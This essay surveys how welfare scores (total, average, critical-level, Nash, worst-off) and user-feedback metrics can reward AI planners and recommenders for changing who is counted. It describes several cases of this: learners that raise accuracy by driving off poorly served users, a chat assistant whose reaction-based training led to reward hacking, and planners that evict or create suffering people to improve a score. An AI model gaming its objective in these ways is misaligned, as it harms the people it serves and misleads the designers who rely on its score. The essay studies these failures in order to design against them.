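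A service can start out equally good for two groups and still drift towards one of them. Suppose it has to guess a single number, and half its users want −1 while the other half want 1. The guess with the smallest average squared error is 0, which suits both groups equally. But if some users happen to leave and 51% of those remaining want 1, the best guess moves to 0.02. The larger group now gets slightly better service, so it keeps more of its users and pulls the guess further towards 1. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a fair starting point like this is unstable if users are sensitive enough to errors. If the service minimizes average absolute error instead, the guess jumps to 1 as soon as most users want 1.

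To test the idea on people, the researchers built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, varying the proportion of each. They paid 1,000 online workers to retype ten tweets each with one of the systems, then asked the workers how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. Running a real service for many rounds would have cost too much, so the researchers used the answers to simulate who would stay. The simulated departures are therefore based on what people said after one short task, and the workers retyped assigned tweets regardless of their own dialect.

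Their remedy changes what the service minimises. It ignores every error below a threshold and squares the amount by which the others exceed it. With a threshold of 0.2, an error of 0.1 counts as 0, an error of 0.4 counts as 0.04, and an error of 0.6 counts as 0.16. The service therefore focuses on the users it serves worst, without needing data on which group they belong to. In the autocomplete test, this raised median satisfaction with the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction with the other tweets fell slightly.

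The researchers acknowledge one weakness, that someone who deliberately feeds the service bad data can look like a badly served minority. A weakness that matters more for a planner is that the remedy still scores only the users who are present. It reduces departures by serving people better, but a planner that could foresee departures could also improve this score by driving the worst-served users away.

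### Learners that gain from an easier audience

The autocomplete service loses users only as a side effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning system would start to benefit from such changes. If a news site can predict 90% of the clicks of half its readers but only 50% of the other half's, its overall accuracy is 70%. It can raise this to 90% by making much better predictions or by losing the second half of its readers.

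The simulated site has several types of reader. At each step, one reader visits, and a small neural network chooses the top article and predicts what the reader will click on. Readers become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they don't. Seeing an article also increases a reader's interest in its topic.

Ordinary training corrects the network after each click and doesn't account for how a recommendation affects who visits next. The researchers compared this with a method that trains twenty networks at once, each with its own readers, and every ten steps replaces the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. A network that happens to have driven away unpredictable readers is more likely to be copied. With this selection, accuracy rose faster, and the mix of readers and their interests changed faster. Among networks more than 60% accurate, those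 trained with selection had changed their readers more than ordinary ones with the same accuracy.

The readership also changed under ordinary training, because the researchers had built that into the simulation. In most runs, only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show how strong the effect is on a real site, but it does show that changing the training method can make the effect appear while the score stays the same.

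A designer might try to prevent this by setting the discount factor to 0, so that the learner gains nothing from a better audience later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which an action loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. Learners with a discount factor of 0 normally avoided the action, but they often took it when training selected among many copies of the learner. Moving the learners between separate copies of the game, so that other learners received the benefits of their actions, largely solved the problem in this game but didn't work well on the simulated news site.

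### Recommenders and chat assistants since 2025

These experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used small models and simulated departures. More recent work describes the same loop. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a platform makes recommendations only to users it expects to be interested. The others leave, and new users replace them, drawn from two groups in proportion to each group's current share. One group ended up with 8.9% of the users, and in both groups only the more interested people stayed. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains that this can happen without any change in users' tastes, because recommendations affect who stays, and who stays affects who joins.

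Surveys of chat assistant users have the same weakness. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) compares user satisfaction across seven assistants and warns that less satisfied people are more likely to have stopped using a product, which would leave them out of the survey.

Feedback buttons produce an even more selective sample of users. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs up or down to fewer than 2% of the reports written by Asta, an AI research assistant. The researchers used link clicks instead, partly because users who clicked were more likely to return than users who gave a thumbs up.

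In the largest recent study of such ratings, *Who's in Charge* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed over 500,000 conversations with the Claude assistant that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story. These became more common among the rated conversations, but the researchers couldn't tell why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also change the sample, since users would have fewer simple mistakes to complain about.

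Live experiments don't automatically solve this. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to two random groups of users and compares the results. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows mathematically that when users adapt to a chatbot, such a test measures each version on the questions people ask after adapting to it. Suppose a new version answers 90% of easy questions well and 50% of hard ones. If half the questions are hard, it scores 70%. If users learn to ask it fewer hard questions, so that only a fifth are hard, it scores 82% even though its answers haven't improved. The 82% may still be the right figure for predicting results after launch, but it isn't a measure of the chatbot's ability.

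None of these studies shows a deployed recommender or assistant raising its average satisfaction by changing its users. The effect is plausible but would be easy to miss with these measurements. To find it, a company would have to follow the people who left or stopped giving ratings. Diaz (2024) similarly argues in *Pessimistic Evaluation* that averaging over subscribers alone ignores what happens to the people a search engine or recommender serves badly.

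### Happiness as a proxy

In a simulated town, happiness is a number that the program stores. With real people, an AI has to infer happiness from proxies such as what they say, what they click on or how they look.

In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then rewarding more powerful machines when people were happy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that a machine rewarded for smiles might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine that powerful would recognise expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures wouldn't fool it. Yudkowsky answered that a machine trained on photographs of happy people can learn to value either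 happiness or smiling faces. Both fit the photographs, and the difference affects what the machine does only when it can make things that weren't in them.

Hibbard was probably right that a capable AI could tell a molecular smile from a happy person, but its reward might still count both. Similarly, the larger networks that stopped their cars on the highway could do so without confusing speed with reaching a destination.

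In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives two examples that involve real people. An AI told to make us smile might paralyse our facial muscles into permanent smiles. If we tell it to make us happy instead, it might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. The second goal is closer to what we want, but it still leaves out the reasons people have for being happy.

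Current systems show milder versions of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chat assistant to write replies that users would give a "Love" reaction. In live tests, one trained version received 28% more of these reactions, up from 1,000 per million prompts to 1,280, but the training also led to reward hacking. Even after the increase, the meter recorded nothing for more than 99.8% of prompts.

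Approval can also be high when a conversation may be harming someone. In the Claude data, conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have already adopted false beliefs. Ratings were much lower when users had acted on Claude's advice, and many of these users expressed regret. A rating given straight after a reply will usually come too early to reflect that regret. Sharma and colleagues then tested a model that Anthropic, Claude's developer, had trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not make potentially harmful replies much more or less common, so the bias in raw ratings need not carry over in full to a trained assistant.

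Better questions may help. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that, in live tests, training a video recommender on questionnaire answers raised satisfaction, watch time and a seven-day measure of how long people kept using the app. The seven-day measure is useful because it would fall if dissatisfied people left. But people can watch for longer without being better off, and the questionnaire still covers only those who answer it.

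### A definition of happiness for learning agents

The inhabitants of a simulation may be learning programs themselves, in which case the designer has to decide what their happiness is. The obvious choice is their reward. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reject this, because adding 5 to every reward would make an agent seem much happier without changing its problem in any way. They compare reward to pleasure and define happiness as the difference between how things turned out and what the agent expected:

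happiness = r + γV′ − V

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total discounted reward the agent expected before this step, and V′ is what it expects from now on. They leave aside whether the agent has conscious experience.

Happiness can come from an unexpectedly good reward or from good news about the future. In one of the paper's examples, a plane passenger receives a free drink just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. The drink gives her some happiness, but the news takes away far more by lowering her expectations, so she is unhappy overall.

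Under this definition, an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because only luck can surprise it, and good and bad luck cancel out. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an inhabitant knows it will get a reward of 10 at every step. Its discounted future rewards total 100, so its happiness is 10 + 90 − 100, or 0. For an inhabitant that knows it will get 1 at every step, the sum is 1 + 9 − 10, which is also 0.

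If this were the population score, a rich town and a poor one would both score 0 once their inhabitants knew what to expect, and so would an empty town. But a newcomer who expected nothing, and learned after one step that the future was worth 100, would score 10 + 90 − 0, or 100. The planner could raise the score by continually bringing in people who expected nothing. It could also reset everyone's expectations to zero each night, between readings, and gain the 100 points again in the morning.

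Measuring happiness over a whole life instead doesn't remove the incentive to bring in pessimists. If we add up an inhabitant's happiness at every step, discounting by γ, each V′ cancels the next step's V. Only the rewards and the first expectation remain:

lifetime happiness = discounted rewards − what the inhabitant expected at the start

An inhabitant can therefore score highly by having a good life or by starting with low expectations. Daswani and Leike don't propose their definition as something for a planner to maximise. They tested it on data from a smartphone experiment in which people gambled and reported their happiness. Its correlation with the reports was 0.56, compared with 0.59 for a model that just added up rewards, so their definition fit the data no better than the simpler one.

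### Wrong meter or wrong aggregate

A population score can go wrong because the meter misreads how well individuals are doing, or because the aggregate, the rule that turns the readings into one number, rewards the wrong population even when every reading is correct. To tell which is at fault, the designer can ask whether the harmful policy would still score best if everyone's welfare were measured perfectly. If it would, the problem is in the aggregate, and otherwise it is in the meter.

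A perfect meter would remove the reward for paralysed smiles. It would also solve the highway example with ten cars, if journey time is what matters to people. Holding one car for an hour makes its driver's journey 59 minutes longer and saves the other nine drivers only a minute each, so the average journey time rises. But if a hundred other drivers each save a minute, holding the car lowers the average, even if every journey time is measured correctly. Some people would accept this trade and others would call it unfair to the driver on the ramp. Better measurement can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how to combine the journey times.

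Diaz gives a smaller example of such a disagreement. One system serves three users at 1, 0 and 0, and another serves all three at 0.3. The first has the higher average, at 0.33 against 0.30, but the second scores higher when the score is based on the worst-served user. Choosing a formula still doesn't settle whom to count. If the two users at 0 quit, the first system scores 1 on both measures.

The shrinking group of badly served users is also a problem with the aggregate. The error rates in that example were exact, and the average improved only because it no longer included the users who had left. The fountains in Micropolis lower the crime figure in a similar way, by adding correct readings from places where nobody lives.

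Yudkowsky's smiley-face example combines both problems. The meter measures smiling faces instead of happiness, and the reward grows with the number of faces. If the machine averaged its readings, one perfect smile would be enough. A machine that added up readings from a perfect meter might instead fill the galaxy with happy minds. Many people would consider that a great improvement, though some would still not want it.

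Improving the meter can make a bad aggregate more harmful. Suppose the four inhabitants at 9, 8, 7 and 2 live under a planner that maximises the average of those present. If a poor meter reads 6 for all of them, the planner gains nothing by evicting anyone. If the meter is perfect, the planner can raise its score by evicting the inhabitant at 2.

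## Other scores and what each one costs

A designer who distrusts both the total and the average can look for a formula between them. Most people seem to want something like this, judging by nine online experiments with 5,776 participants reported in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022).

### How people weigh the total and the average

In four of the experiments, Americans chose between imaginary populations. When everyone in both was equally happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000. This preference faded as the populations grew, and participants slightly preferred a billion people to ten billion, although the researchers had told them to assume no crowding or shortages. When total happiness was equal, participants clearly preferred 4,000 people at 60 to 6,000 at 40, on a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to 100 (the greatest bliss).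 Fewer than half noticed that the totals were equal, but those who calculated them correctly gave much the same answers.

Another experiment made total and average happiness conflict by asking participants to compare 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 with a larger, less happy population. They answered on a scale from 1 (the small population was definitely better) to 7 (the large one was definitely better), where 4 meant the two were equally good.

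| Larger population | Average answer when told to follow gut feeling | Average answer when told to reflect |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

With both groups combined, participants were roughly indifferent when the larger population had a happiness level of 70. At a level of 50, they still leaned towards the thousand very happy people, even when the larger population had 500,000 times as much total happiness. Reflection moved answers towards the population with more total happiness.

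Participants also tended to favour the higher average when everyone was miserable. They slightly preferred a population of 1,000 people at −100 and 1,000 at −90 to one with only the 1,000 people at −100. If this is a mistake, it is the same one as in Parfit's Hell Three. But when Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms whether it is good for such people to come into existence, participants said it was bad. In a separate experiment, participants judged a population better than none only if it had at least about three extremely happy people for every extremely unhappy one. Later experiments with other intensities of happiness and unhappiness found ratios between about 1.5 and 3.

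Caviola and colleagues don't claim to have measured how much weight people give to each principle. The scale capped the average at 100 but not the total, so it was easier to see that 90 is a good average than that 9 million is a good total. Participants also judged outcomes, not actions. In preliminary studies, people required a higher proportion of happiness when asked whether they would press a button to create a population, which is closer to what a planner does. The researchers excluded 96 of the 622 people recruited for the experiment in the table because they wrongly thought that someone at 0 would be extremely unhappy. A designer who asks the public to set a happiness meter should expect the same confusion.

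### Six scores in one town

The table applies six scores to the town when its 1,000 units of food are shared equally. Here w is one person's welfare, S is the sum of everyone's welfare and N is the number of people.

| Score | Formula | Best town if welfare is ln(c) | Best town if welfare is √c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | S | 368 people at 1 | no limit |
| Average | S/N | 1 person at 6.9 | 1 person at 31.6 |
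| Critical level of 1 | S − N | 135 people at 2 | 250 people at 2 |
| Variable value | (S/N) × N/(N + 50) | 78 people at 2.55 | 50 people at 4.47 |
| Worst-off | lowest w | 1 person at 6.9 | 1 person at 31.6 |
| Nash welfare | w₁ × w₂ × … × w_N | 171 people at 1.76 | 368 people at 1.65 |

The critical-level, variable-value and Nash scores all lead to a moderately sized town under both welfare functions, including the one under which the sum had no limit. Each score has a drawback that doesn't appear in this simple town.

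### Critical levels

A critical-level score subtracts a fixed amount α from total welfare for each person, giving S − αN. A newcomer who affects nobody else raises the score only if their welfare is above α. When welfare is ln(c), each newcomer also lowers the others' combined welfare by one point, so the score is highest when everyone's welfare is α + 1. An α of 1 gives 135 people with a welfare of 2 each, and an α of 2 gives about 50 people with a welfare of 3 each.

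The arithmetic is the same as raising the zero level by α, but the designer now accepts that a life between 0 and α is worth living and still counts it as a loss. This leads to a version of the sadistic conclusion. With α at 1, adding one person at −5 lowers the score by 6, while adding twenty people at 0.5 lowers it by 10, so the planner would create the person who suffers. For any number of tormented people, some larger number of people at 0.5 would lower the score more. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe this as arguably a greater drawback than the repugnant conclusion.

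Like a raised zero level, a critical level can reward removing people whose lives are worth living, such as the inhabitant at 2 when α is 3. The designer can avoid this by subtracting α once, at birth, instead of at every step. A death then doesn't undo the subtraction, so the planner gains nothing by removing someone whose remaining life is above zero, unless the others would get more happiness from that person's food.

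### Variable value

Hurka proposed variable-value scores in 1983 as a compromise between the sum and the average. The score is the average multiplied by a factor that rises with the population but never passes a fixed limit. In the table the factor is N/(N + 50), which is 0.5 for 50 people and 0.95 for 950. Adding people therefore affects the score a lot in a small town, but the effect shrinks to almost nothing as the town grows.

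Since the average is S/N, this score simplifies to S/(N + 50), which is the average the town would have if it also contained fifty people at zero. Under this score, unlike the sum and the critical-level score, the residents get part of the benefit of a better harvest. With logarithmic welfare, the highest-scoring town has 78 people at 2.55 when there are 1,000 units of food, and 100 people at 3.0 when there are 2,000.

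In a large town, this score has the same faults as the average. Four inhabitants at 9, 8, 7 and 2 score 26/(4 + 50), or 0.48, and evicting the unhappiest lowers this to 24/(3 + 50), or 0.45. But if a hundred people live at each of those levels, evicting the hundred at 2 raises the score from 5.8 to 6.9. A designer who tests the score on a small town would see no evictions and might be surprised by them in a large one. The sadistic conclusion also returns. In a town of 1,000 people at 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the score less than adding two people at 1.

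Both compromises can reproduce most of the survey answers about happy populations. A critical level of about 70, or a variable-value score with 435 in place of 50, makes 1,000 people at 100 and 100,000 people at 70 equally good. Each then favours the larger population when it is at 90, and the smaller one in all three comparisons where the larger is at 50. Neither reproduces the preference for adding people at −90, and this failure seems to count in favour of both compromises.

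### Counting only the people who already exist

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Scores based on this idea are called person-affecting, because an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. The simplest such score adds up the welfare of the people who were alive when the planner started and leaves out everyone born later.

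If the food town starts with 100 people, such a planner allows no births, because newcomers would eat food and their welfare would not count toward the score. Each founder then has a welfare of 2.30. But suppose newcomers can farm, and each can grow 5 units of food a day while living on half a unit, at a welfare of −0.7. The planner would create as many newcomers as it could, purely to give their surplus food to the founders.

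To prevent this, the designer could count a newcomer's welfare when it is negative and ignore it when it is positive. Philosophers call this view the asymmetry. But then a newcomer's own welfare could never raise the score, only lower it. If 99 out of 100 newcomers would live at 9 and one at −1, the planner would count one point of loss and no gain. It would stop all births unless newcomers were useful to the founders.

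A single score also can't represent the view that adding a person is neutral. Imagine three towns that are identical, except that the first has no newcomer, the second has a newcomer whose happiness is 4, and the third has the same newcomer with a happiness of 6. If adding the newcomer is neutral in both cases, all three towns must have the same score. But the third is better than the second, because the same person is happier in it.

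A designer might try to avoid this by updating the list, so that each reward is the change in welfare among people present both before and after the step. The planner could then create someone at −10 without losing points, because that person wasn't there before, and later gain 10 points by raising them to 0.

The survey gives little support to neutrality. Participants thought that adding a happy person made a world better, and that adding an unhappy person made it worse by about the same amount.

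### The worst-off rule

A score equal to the welfare of the worst-off inhabitant protects the poor when the population is fixed. When the planner can remove people, it rewards evicting the unhappiest even more than the average does. Removing the inhabitant at 2 raises the minimum from 2 to 7, a gain of 5 points, compared with 1.5 for the average. The score also favours a tiny population, because newcomers never raise it unless they help the person at the bottom.

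Tarsney and Thomas describe critical-level leximin, a version that can compare populations of different sizes. If two populations are the same size, it compares the worst-off person in each, then the second worst-off if those are equal, and so on. If one population is smaller, it first adds imaginary people at the critical level until the sizes match. With a critical level of 1, evicting the inhabitant at 2 counts as replacing them with someone at 1, so the planner doesn't evict them.

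In the food town, however, this rule leads to crowding. To compare a town of 300 people at 1.2 with a town of 367 at 1.002, we add 67 imaginary people to the smaller town at the critical level of 1. Those imaginary people are then the worst off, so the larger town ranks higher. The best population is the largest one that keeps everyone above the critical level. With a critical level of 0, that is 999 people at 0.001, which leaves each of them worse off than maximizing the plain sum ever does here.

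A less extreme rule gives everyone some weight, but less to the better off. The worst-off person's welfare might be multiplied by 0.99, the next person's by 0.99², and so on. The best food town then has about 129 people at 2.05. But as the town grows, the weight of the best-off people falls almost to zero, and a new arrival near the bottom lowers the weight of everyone better off. In a town of 500 people at 100, adding someone at 99 lowers the score. Tarsney and Thomas call a general result of this kind the "Snobbish Conclusion" and say it seems crazy to them.

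### Nash welfare

Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies everyone's welfare together. For the four inhabitants it is 9 × 8 × 7 × 2, or 1,008. Giving an extra point to the one at 2 adds 504, while giving it to the one at 9 adds 112, so the planner has a strong reason to help the worst off. As long as the population is fixed, the choice of units doesn't change how outcomes rank. Doubling every reading, for example, multiplies every possible product by 16.

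The product loses this advantage when people can be born. Each newcomer multiplies the product by their own welfare, so the score rises only if that welfare is above 1. The score also rises when someone whose welfare is below 1 leaves. This makes 1 a critical level, though nobody chose it. If the designer multiplies all the readings by ten, the best size for the food town grows from 171 people to 564, although food and happiness work as before. If the meter runs from 0 to 1, every newcomer who isn't perfectly happy lowers the product, so the planner scores highest with as few people as possible.

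The score gives absurd results when welfare is negative or zero. Adding two people at −10 would multiply the town's score by 100, and a single person at 0 makes the score 0, whatever happens to everyone else. Taking the Nth root of the product gives the geometric mean, which removes the accidental critical level but brings back the incentive to evict. Removing the inhabitant at 2 raises the geometric mean from 5.6 to 8.0.

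### Why no ranking passes every test

Arrhenius proved six theorems which suggest that every possible score has some bad result. Each theorem shows that no ranking of populations can meet all of a few conditions that any reasonable ranking should meet. Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* sets out the five conditions of the sixth theorem. The list below gives them in plain words, each with a score that breaks it.

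| Condition | A score that breaks it |
|---|---|
| If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better. | Number of inhabitants |
| A slight loss for one person is acceptable if enough others go from barely good lives to very good ones. | Worst-off rule |
| A slight loss for one better-off person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level. | Welfare of the best-off person |
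| For some number of bad lives, adding any number of good lives instead is never worse. | Critical level above zero |
| For some number of terrible lives, adding enough very good lives is at least as good as adding those terrible lives and any number of barely good ones. | Sum |

The conflict among the conditions comes mostly from the second and third. Each allows a slight loss for one person in return for gains to many others. Applying them repeatedly can take someone from a wonderful life to a terrible one, with every step counting as no worse than the last. The resulting ranking conflicts with the other conditions.

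This argument assumes that small steps connect any two levels of welfare, and Thornley explains how we could avoid its conclusion by rejecting that assumption. In an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a soul chooses between the life of the composer Haydn and the life of an oyster, which has only mild pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. If no oyster life, however long, could be as good as Haydn's, then adding days one at a time will never connect the two. We could then record welfare as two numbers, one for things like love and autonomy and one for simple pleasures, and compare the second only when the first is equal. Adding up each number separately across the population gives a ranking that meets all five conditions.

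This escape does little for most designers. A happiness variable that runs from 0 to 100 in hundredths has only 10,001 possible values, and small steps connect them all. Even if a designer stored two numbers, Thornley's main result would still apply. It replaces the slight losses with slightly higher risks of a loss, and a planner in a world with any randomness chooses between risks all the time. When many others would gain a lot, a tiny extra risk to one person is as hard to refuse as a slight loss, so the contradiction returns.

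Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, suggests that vagueness about which populations are better might avoid or soften the theorems. A program could represent this vagueness only by leaving some pairs of towns unranked.

### Uncertain and partial objectives

Eckersley concludes from theorems like these that an AI making important decisions about people shouldn't have an objective that ranks every outcome with certainty. Its objective could instead leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or assign probabilities to several rankings. The theorems also show how much uncertainty is needed. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of Arrhenius's five conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition must add up to at least 100%, and at least one condition must have at least a 20% chance of being broken.

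A planner who is unsure which score is right can give each one a weight and add them up, but the result can then depend on the size of the world. Greaves and Ord show that as more lives are at stake, maximising expected value across theories increasingly favours the total and critical-level views, even for someone who thinks those views are probably wrong. Suppose welfare is logarithmic and a planner gives the sum a weight of 1% and the average 99%. With 1,000 units of food, the highest-scoring town has one inhabitant. With 10,000 units, it has about 3,580, close to the 3,679 that would maximise the sum alone.

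A partial objective avoids this because it doesn't trade one score against the other. For example, the designer could allow a change only if it raises both the sum and the average. With the four inhabitants, this rules out both adding someone at 4 and evicting the person at 2, but it allows the planner to raise the person at 2 to 4. It also blocks the first step of Huemer's series, where the average falls from 100 to 2. Since every permitted change raises the average, no series of them can end with a lower average than it started with.

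The rule still has a serious gap, because it lets the planner replace the inhabitant at 2 with a newcomer at 5, which raises the sum to 29 and the average to 7.25. It also blocks some changes that most people would welcome, such as adding a contented resident at 6 to a town that averages 6.5. And it doesn't refute Arrhenius, because the theorem Thornley describes also covers incomplete rankings. A partial objective fails the theorem's conditions by leaving pairs unranked instead of ranking them the wrong way round. That is safer only if the planner responds sensibly to an unranked pair, such as by leaving the town alone or asking a person.

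Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, reply that the impossibility theorem applies only to rankings that ignore the mental states of the people doing the ranking. We call the huge population repugnant because of how we feel when we imagine reaching it from here, and a score based only on the welfare of future people leaves that feeling out. People who already lived in the huge population might find moving to the small one just as repugnant, since that could involve genocide. Aliman and Kester therefore want an AI to score the whole change, including the starting point and the action, as the people affected would judge it.

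This is a good reason to care how a planner reaches a population. A score that took account of the eviction itself could treat evicting an inhabitant differently from never creating one. But it avoids the theorem by ranking whole changes rather than populations, and people's judgements of whole changes may be no more consistent. The survey participants who rejected adding miserable people in general also leaned towards adding them in a particular case. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) concedes that its simple version of the idea wouldn't scale and that it hasn't specified how to combine the judgements of a whole society, which is the problem the designer started with.

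### When an average behaves like a critical level

The variable-value score acted like an average that included fifty extra people at zero. Tarsney and Thomas prove a more general result about people whom the planner can't affect. Suppose there are B of them, with an average welfare of b, as well as the N people whose welfare the planner controls. The average over everyone is

(S + bB)/(N + B) = b + (S − bN)/(N + B)

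The numerator of the last fraction, S − bN, is a critical-level score with critical level b. If B is very large, changing N hardly affects the denominator, so the population with the higher critical-level score also has the higher average.

Tarsney and Thomas also work out how large the background has to be. In the earlier choice between adding 100 people at 100 and 20,000 people at 1, with everyone else at 0, the average favours the first option if there are fewer than 19,800 people in the background and the second if there are more. Variable-value scores approach a critical-level score in the same way, though no single threshold applies to all of them.

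In the real world, the background population is enormous. Using deliberately cautious assumptions, Tarsney and Thomas estimate that about 660 quadrillion mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct. An AI that averaged happiness over all of them would rank the options in almost any decision about people the same way as an AI using a critical-level score.

A new simulated town of 25 people has no background population, so the theorem does not apply and the average creates its usual incentives. If the designer uses a lifetime average, this changes as the town ages, because the dead become part of the background. In the example with a final generation, the best size for that generation was about 355 people when the 10,000 earlier inhabitants were at 0, but it would be about 50 if they had averaged 2. The same formula can therefore give the highest score to a tiny population in a short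 test and to a much larger one in a long run.

A programmer could cause the same shift by accident. Suppose a town contains 10,000 background characters, such as shopkeepers, whose happiness is always 0, and the program includes them in the average. The planner can't change them, but they still make it fill the town almost as a planner scored on total happiness would. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that this dependence on unaffected people could leave an agent open to manipulation.

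The designer could average only over people living now or later, but the planner may then work against its own future choices. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, the planner must first create either someone at 0 who will be gone by tomorrow or someone at −1 who will still be alive then. Tomorrow it must create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If it starts with the person at 0, tomorrow's average will include only the new people, so it will choose the one at 6. If it starts with the person at −1, it will choose the three at 5, because they bring tomorrow's average to 3.5 instead of 2.5. Today's average also includes the person at 0, so the first path scores 3 today and the second scores 3.5. The planner therefore creates the person at −1, who suffers, even though creating the person at 0 and then the three at 5 would have been better by both days' averages.

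### Limits that leave the formula alone

A designer can keep an ordinary score and restrict what the planner does with it. The most direct restriction is to take births and deaths out of the planner's control. If the program keeps the number of inhabitants constant, the same policies maximize both total and average happiness.

A planner without buttons for births and evictions can still change the size of the population if it controls food, housing or medicine. It could let the inhabitant at 2 starve, or discourage births by building only small flats. Even the agents in Sugarscape, which never decided whether to have children, changed the birth rate by where they moved. To prevent this, the designer has to keep the population constant whatever the planner does, for example by replacing anyone who dies. The planner can still gain from a death if the replacement is happier, unless the dead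 person stays on the register at zero and the replacement doesn't count. And a planner that can't affect the size of the population can't respond when a town is too crowded to feed itself.

Bounds on the population are easier to add but prevent fewer problems. Suppose the food town must have between 100 and 500 people. If welfare is √c, a summing planner chooses 500 and an averaging planner chooses 100, so the designer's bounds determine the population in both cases. An averaging planner can still replace unhappy people with happier ones, because that doesn't change the number of people.

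Targets give the planner less reason to go to extremes. A population target, like the one for Earle's agents, still requires someone to choose the population size, but a welfare target leaves the size open. If the planner must bring average welfare to at least 2 in the food town with logarithmic welfare, any population up to 135 meets the target, and shrinking the town further doesn't raise the score. But a target doesn't determine how the planner reaches it. If the target is an average of 8, evicting the inhabitant whose welfare is 2 meets it exactly, and may be easier than making anyone happier.

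Reporting several measures can show the designer how the planner raised its score, though it doesn't restrict what the planner does. The sum, the average, the lowest welfare and the numbers of births, deaths and departures would reveal most of the cases so far. The average for the original inhabitants, counting anyone who has died or left as zero, would help with replacements. If the inhabitant at 2 is replaced by a newcomer at 5, the ordinary average rises from 6.5 to 7.25, but the average for the original inhabitants falls to 6. If the inhabitant rises from 2 to 4 instead, both averages rise to 7.

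This is a person-affecting score, and as a goal it would encourage the planner to exploit newcomers. Reporting it alongside the others creates no such incentive, as long as nobody uses it to reward the planner or to choose which trained copies to keep. The score falls when founders die of old age, so the designer should compare it with the score from a run in which the planner does nothing. The reports also describe what has already happened, so someone has to read them before the planner makes a change that can't be undone.
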